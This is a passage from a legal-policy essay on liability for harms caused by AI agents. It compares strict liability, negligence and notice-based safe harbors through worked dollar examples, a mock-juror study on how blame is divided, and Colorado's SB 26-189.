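Kolt's criteria can also conflict. A user who tells his agent to post a false review could have prevented the harm at no cost, but he may be unable to compensate the victim. One solution is to let the victim collect from a company that shares the fault and can pay, and let that company recover what it can from the user.

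### What a careful company would have known

The safe harbor in section 512 depends largely on what a host knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) favor objective standards, which compare a company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. Today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that requires a guilty state of mind could leave nobody liable for what the programs do.

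They also argue that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with an AI agent. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if nobody complained beforehand. A safe harbor for deployers would break this principle, because a company could gain immunity by having software do the same job. But equal treatment might not help the chair-rental shop, because its loss was purely financial.

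The law sometimes requires proof of what a defendant actually knew or intended, partly because a stricter rule would discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But the company liable for the program does have such a liberty and can be deterred from using it. Hosts facing liability remove lawful posts, and a deployer could similarly stop its agent from writing anything critical. An objective standard, which requires no proof of knowledge or intent, is therefore easier to defend for orders, payments and deletions than for speech.

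One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would give each company duties that match its role. To guard against false accusations, designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the model, and keep updating it. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. Users would have to take reasonable steps to check an accusation before publishing it.

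### Adjusting ordinary tort law

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues for refining tort law based on the incentives that different rules create. If companies are never liable, they have no financial reason to protect strangers. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was careful, so it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it expects to prevent. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, and otherwise the victim bears the loss. A careful company therefore has little reason to run fewer agents, even if each one adds some risk.

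Leaving the loss with victims is useful only if they can do something to avoid it. Herbosch points out that a cyclist can't guard against a faulty self-driving system in the car behind her if she doesn't know it's there. The case of the chair-rental shop is less clear, because its owner could limit repeat orders on her own website.

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for most harm, except where a deployer made a free and informed choice or where the agent's benefits go largely to other people. For example, if a self-driving system makes roads safer for everyone, he would spread some of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. Deployers would remain liable for negligence, but the more they knew about the agent, the more care they would owe. A deployer that fully understood a simple agent might face something close to strict liability.

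This would encourage developers to tell deployers about an agent's weaknesses. It might also encourage them to publish very long warnings and then claim that any small business that deployed the agent had made an informed choice. Herbosch partly addresses this problem by also considering the agent's complexity and the deployer's expertise.

A victim would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused her loss. Suppose a well-trained agent floods one shop in every 10,000 errands, while a badly trained one floods four. Three of those four floods are due to the bad training, so a shop owner could show that it probably caused hers. If the well-trained agent would have flooded three shops, the probability is only 25% and she would lose. Some courts in medical cases compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A court taking a similar approach here could award her 25% of her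 loss, or $1,250 if she lost $5,000. Herbosch would consider extending that approach, or requiring companies to prove that their carelessness did not cause the loss.

### Three faults and three routes for a notice

The chair-rental example could involve a defect in the model, a bad configuration by the deployer, a harmful instruction from the user, or some combination. Responsibility under the criteria differs in each case.

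| Fault | Example | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who has the information | Who can usually pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model defect | The model mistakes slow pages for failures | Developer, if many deployers use the model | Developer, once deployers report the problem | Developer |
| Bad configuration | The ordering tool has no limit on repeat orders | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if large or insured |
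| Harmful instruction | The user dictates a false review | User | User, and the deployer from its logs | Sometimes nobody |

The shop owner can't be expected to know which fault caused the thirty orders. She should be able to send one notice to the deployer, which should stop the errand, save the records and look for the cause. The deployer could run the same errand against a dummy shop with slow pages, first with its own settings and then with the developer's recommended ones. If the repeat orders stop with the recommended settings, the deployer's settings are probably at fault.

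If the problem continues, the deployer should send the developer the model's version, its own settings and enough of the log to reproduce the problem, with the user's private details removed. The developer may receive reports of the same fault from ten deployers, even if each has seen it only once. It should then warn every deployer that uses the model, which it could do within a day or two even if repairing the model takes weeks.

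If the user gave a harmful instruction, the deployer should block the task, warn the user, and keep a record of their identity in case a court orders disclosure.

Each company should lose protection for failing to do its own part:

- **The deployer** loses it by failing to stop the errand in time, keeping the notice from the developer, or running the agent without a workable limit after learning of the fault. It can't excuse the last of these by saying that it is waiting for a new model.
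- **The developer** loses it if it has enough information to reproduce the fault but fails to warn deployers promptly or repair the model within a reasonable time. The deadline should run from when the report reaches the developer.
- **The user** gets no safe harbor for a harmful instruction, just as section 512 gives none to someone who uploads a pirated film. A user who gave a reasonable instruction should not become liable because the agent carried it out badly.

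One company's carelessness should not excuse another's. Tesla has argued that a driver's negligence relieved it of liability for a crash involving one of its semi-autonomous cars. Herbosch thinks this argument will rarely succeed in AI cases, because American law can also hold a company liable for making someone else's negligence possible. He adds that accepting the argument would encourage developers to build products that shift the blame to deployers.

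### A loss of $1,000 an hour

Suppose an agent causes a business to lose $1,000 an hour. The business sends a notice at hour 10. Two hours is a reasonable time to respond, but the deployer doesn't stop the agent until hour 30. The business loses $10,000 before the notice, $2,000 during the response period and $18,000 after that period.

The table compares what the deployer would pay, assuming that the business can prove its case, the law allows claims for this kind of loss, and a deployer without a safe harbor would be liable for the full loss.

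| Rule | Deployer pays after stopping at hour 30 | Victim bears | Deployer would pay after stopping at hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Negligence, if the deployer set up the agent carelessly | $30,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Negligence, if only the slow response was careless | $18,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Safe harbor lost only for late harm | $18,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
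| Safe harbor lost entirely | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under all five rules, the deployer saves at least $18,000 by stopping at hour 12 instead of hour 30. The rules differ more in how they treat precautions taken before the notice. Suppose a limit that costs $3,000 to build would have prevented the whole loss. Under strict liability, even a deployer sure that it could respond by hour 12 would save $12,000 in liability by building the limit, while under either safe harbor it would save nothing.

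If the deployer set up its agent carefully, a safe harbor lost only for late harm produces the same result as a negligence rule. The safe harbor gives extra protection only to deployers that were careless before the notice, and in this example that protection costs their victims $12,000.

Taking away the safe harbor entirely protects the victim of a slow deployer but raises the stakes of the deadline. A deployer that stops the agent at hour 13 owes $13,000 instead of $1,000, so deployers will want to stop agents on weak complaints and argue about when the notice arrived. A slow deployer may owe less than the table shows, because losing a safe harbor doesn't create liability. If it was careful until hour 12 and the underlying law requires negligence, it still owes only $18,000.

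A better rule would hold the deployer liable for harm that occurs after the deadline for acting on a notice, and for earlier harm that it could have prevented with reasonable care. But that is very close to ordinary negligence, so the safe harbor would add little except a clear deadline.

### Who pays the first $12,000

If the deployer loses its safe harbor only for harm that occurs after it fails to act on a notice, the victim bears the first $12,000 of losses unless someone else pays. A user who ordered the harm might owe that amount. So might a developer whose model was defective, unless the developer had its own immunity. The deployer's ordinary liability insurance would not help, because it pays only what the deployer legally owes. The victim would need her own insurance, or a policy that pays regardless of who was at fault.

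Compensation could also come from a fund like the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Haykel describes. That fund pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for agents could pay the business $30,000, recover $18,000 from the deployer and cover the rest from a fee on all deployers.

The agent in the earlier example runs 40,000 errands a week and causes shops to lose $20,000, so a fee of 50 cents an errand would cover the losses. The deployer earns only $1 an errand, so it would have a strong incentive to spend $3,000 on a repair that removed the fee. That incentive would nearly disappear if every deployer paid the same fee regardless of its record. If joining were voluntary, companies with safe agents might stay out, leaving the fund to cover the riskiest agents.

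Haykel also considers protecting developers only from lawsuits by customers who agreed to use their agents, so that strangers could still sue. If deployers got the same protection, the business in the example could claim the full $30,000. But companies can already limit many customers' claims by contract, so they might not accept costly duties in return for this protection.

### When several parties share the fault

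If a jury finds the deployer, the user and the victim all partly at fault, how much the victim receives depends on where she sues. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, she generally receives nothing if she was even 1% at fault, under the rule of contributory negligence. Haykel counts 12 states that reduce her compensation by her share of the fault, however large that share is. Another 33 also reduce it by her share, but she receives nothing once that share reaches 50% in 10 of them or 51% in the other 23.

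States also differ on what happens when one defendant can't pay. Some make each defendant pay only its own share (proportionate liability), while others let the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant (joint and several liability).

Suppose a jury finds the business in the example 10% at fault for its $30,000 loss, the deployer 30% and the user 60%, but the user has no money. Under contributory negligence, the business gets nothing. If the court reduces the award by the business's share of fault and makes each defendant pay only for their own share, the business gets $9,000 from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, it gets $27,000 from the deployer, who can try to recover the user's share from the user.

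Small changes in the percentages can therefore greatly change the award. If the jury found the business 50% responsible, the business could receive up to $15,000 in 23 states and nothing in ten others.

### What mock jurors did

In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four fictional cases, producing 398 sets of answers. Each case involved a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted the records of an electronics store that shared his server. The store's owner had ignored advice to label and back up his files.

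Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They were then told that the AI system couldn't be legally at fault and asked to divide the fault again. Finally, the researchers explained how the law would turn the percentages into money, let participants see the results on a live calculator, and asked them to divide the fault a third time.

At first, 36% of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 97 of the sets of answers used for this part of the analysis. When they could no longer blame it, they moved some of the system's share of the blame to the victim, the user or both in 71 of those 97 sets (73%), instead of moving all of it to the deployer.

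This measure is demanding because it assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI system's entire share. Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. If the deployer absorbed the AI system's share, its own would rise to 55%. If the participant instead kept the other three in proportion, their shares would become about 12%, 47% and 41%, which the measure would count as blame moving to the victim and the user. Compared with that proportional division, the victim or user received extra blame in only 27% of the sets. The higher figure matters more to someone who thinks a company should answer for its software as it would for an employee.

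California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but the company can still blame the user or the victim. In the deleted-records case, participants assigned the store owner an average of 41% of the fault once they could no longer blame the AI. That share would reduce his damages by $41,000 in most states and bar him from recovering anything in a contributory-negligence state.

The researchers also tested whether participants would change their findings to avoid a "liability cliff", a percentage at which the payment suddenly changes. About a third saw rules without a cliff, and the rest saw one rule with a cliff. Participants moved across the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 sets of answers with a cliff (3.9%) and 3 of 131 without one (2.3%). None of the four rules with cliffs had a statistically clear effect alone. Together, they raised the share of findings on the side that favored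 the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6).

Those who crossed a threshold often gave new reasons and didn't mention the money. One cut the victim's share of responsibility from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his compensation, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, without support in the case, that the deployer had promised to keep data safe.

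Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. That would help a victim when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim herself. They think jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is limited, because the study's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone and read short summaries, while real jurors hear evidence and persuade one another.

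The study also didn't test deadlines. If a company lost the safe harbor entirely at hour 12, a short delay would also sharply increase its liability, and jurors who knew this might decide that 13 hours was a reasonable response.

### Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer

The experiment treated the developer and deployer as one company. Colorado has passed a law for cases where they are separate. Senate Bill 26-189 replaced the state's earlier AI Act in May 2026 and will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

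Under Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The rule applies to discrimination claims over important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, when the technology materially influenced the decision. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* notes that the law doesn't expand joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on a developer that has gone bankrupt. Unless another law makes the employer jointly liable, she can collect only $30,000. The EU's Product Liability Directive instead makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

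Finnegan explains that a developer can be liable under the Colorado rule only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. This protects the developer of a scheduling tool if an employer misuses it to reject applicants. Developers may therefore define the intended purpose narrowly to limit their liability.

Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* reports that Colorado's new law voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory conduct. A large developer therefore can't use a contract to make a small employer pay for the developer's discrimination.

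The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known risks and limitations, and to notify them of important updates within a reasonable time. Both companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, which may help show which version of the system made a decision. A safe harbor for agents would also need deployers to pass complaints on to developers.

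Colorado also has a notice rule. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking enforcement action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Sixty days may be reasonable for a missing disclosure, but an agent causing losses of $1,000 an hour would cause $1.44 million in losses in that time.

The Colorado rule would not help the chair-rental shop, since ordering chairs isn't one of the decisions it covers. But lawmakers could divide fault the same way for agents, preferably with joint and several liability so that the victim isn't left with most of the loss if one company goes bankrupt.

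### Which harms suit a notice-based rule

A notice-based rule works best when the harm is repeated, reversible, visible to the victim and modest in size. If the same fault would make an agent flood 100 shops one after another, a complaint from the second shop can protect the remaining 98, but a complaint about a mistake the agent would make only once protects nobody.

For notice-and-takedown to work, the harm should be reversible, because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The harm should also be visible, because someone has to know about it to send a notice. A woman whose job application an agent wrongly rejects may never learn that it scored her lower than a similar man.

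Losses should be modest because victims often have to bear those that occur before the notice. But when each loss is very small, perhaps nobody will bother to complain, even if an agent takes $100,000 by overcharging 50,000 people $2 each. A regulator or consumer group would need the right to complain on behalf of all the victims.

| Harm | Repeated | Reversible | Visible to the victim | Modest | Most suitable rule |
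|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted messages to a business | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Notice |
| Duplicate orders | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Notice, with compensation for early losses |
| Biased screening of job applicants | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No | Testing before deployment, and discrimination law |
| Deletion of a business's only records | Sometimes | No | Yes | Often not | Limits before deployment, and strict liability |
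| Break-ins to other people's computers | Sometimes | Often not | Often late | No | Detection duties, and strict liability |
| Large payments to the wrong person | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Approval limits, strict liability and insurance |

Duties before deployment are most useful for hidden harms and for dangers that a company can predict. For example, an employer can test a hiring agent on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and a deployer can require approval before its agent deletes files in bulk. But no test covers everything, and strict liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that the regulator missed. These duties and strict liability therefore work best together when the harm is large and permanent.

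Strict liability deters a company too weakly when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a deployer with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss this year. The expected harm is $50,000, but the deployer can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $2,000. It has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law required it to buy $5 million of insurance, a fair premium would be about $50,000 plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could charge less if the deployer limited what the agent could spend.

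Insurers may not yet have enough data to set such premiums. Haykel suggests starting with no-fault compensation in a narrow field, such as unauthorized transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. The payment records would show who lost money, how much and to which agent, and insurers could use them to price other risks.
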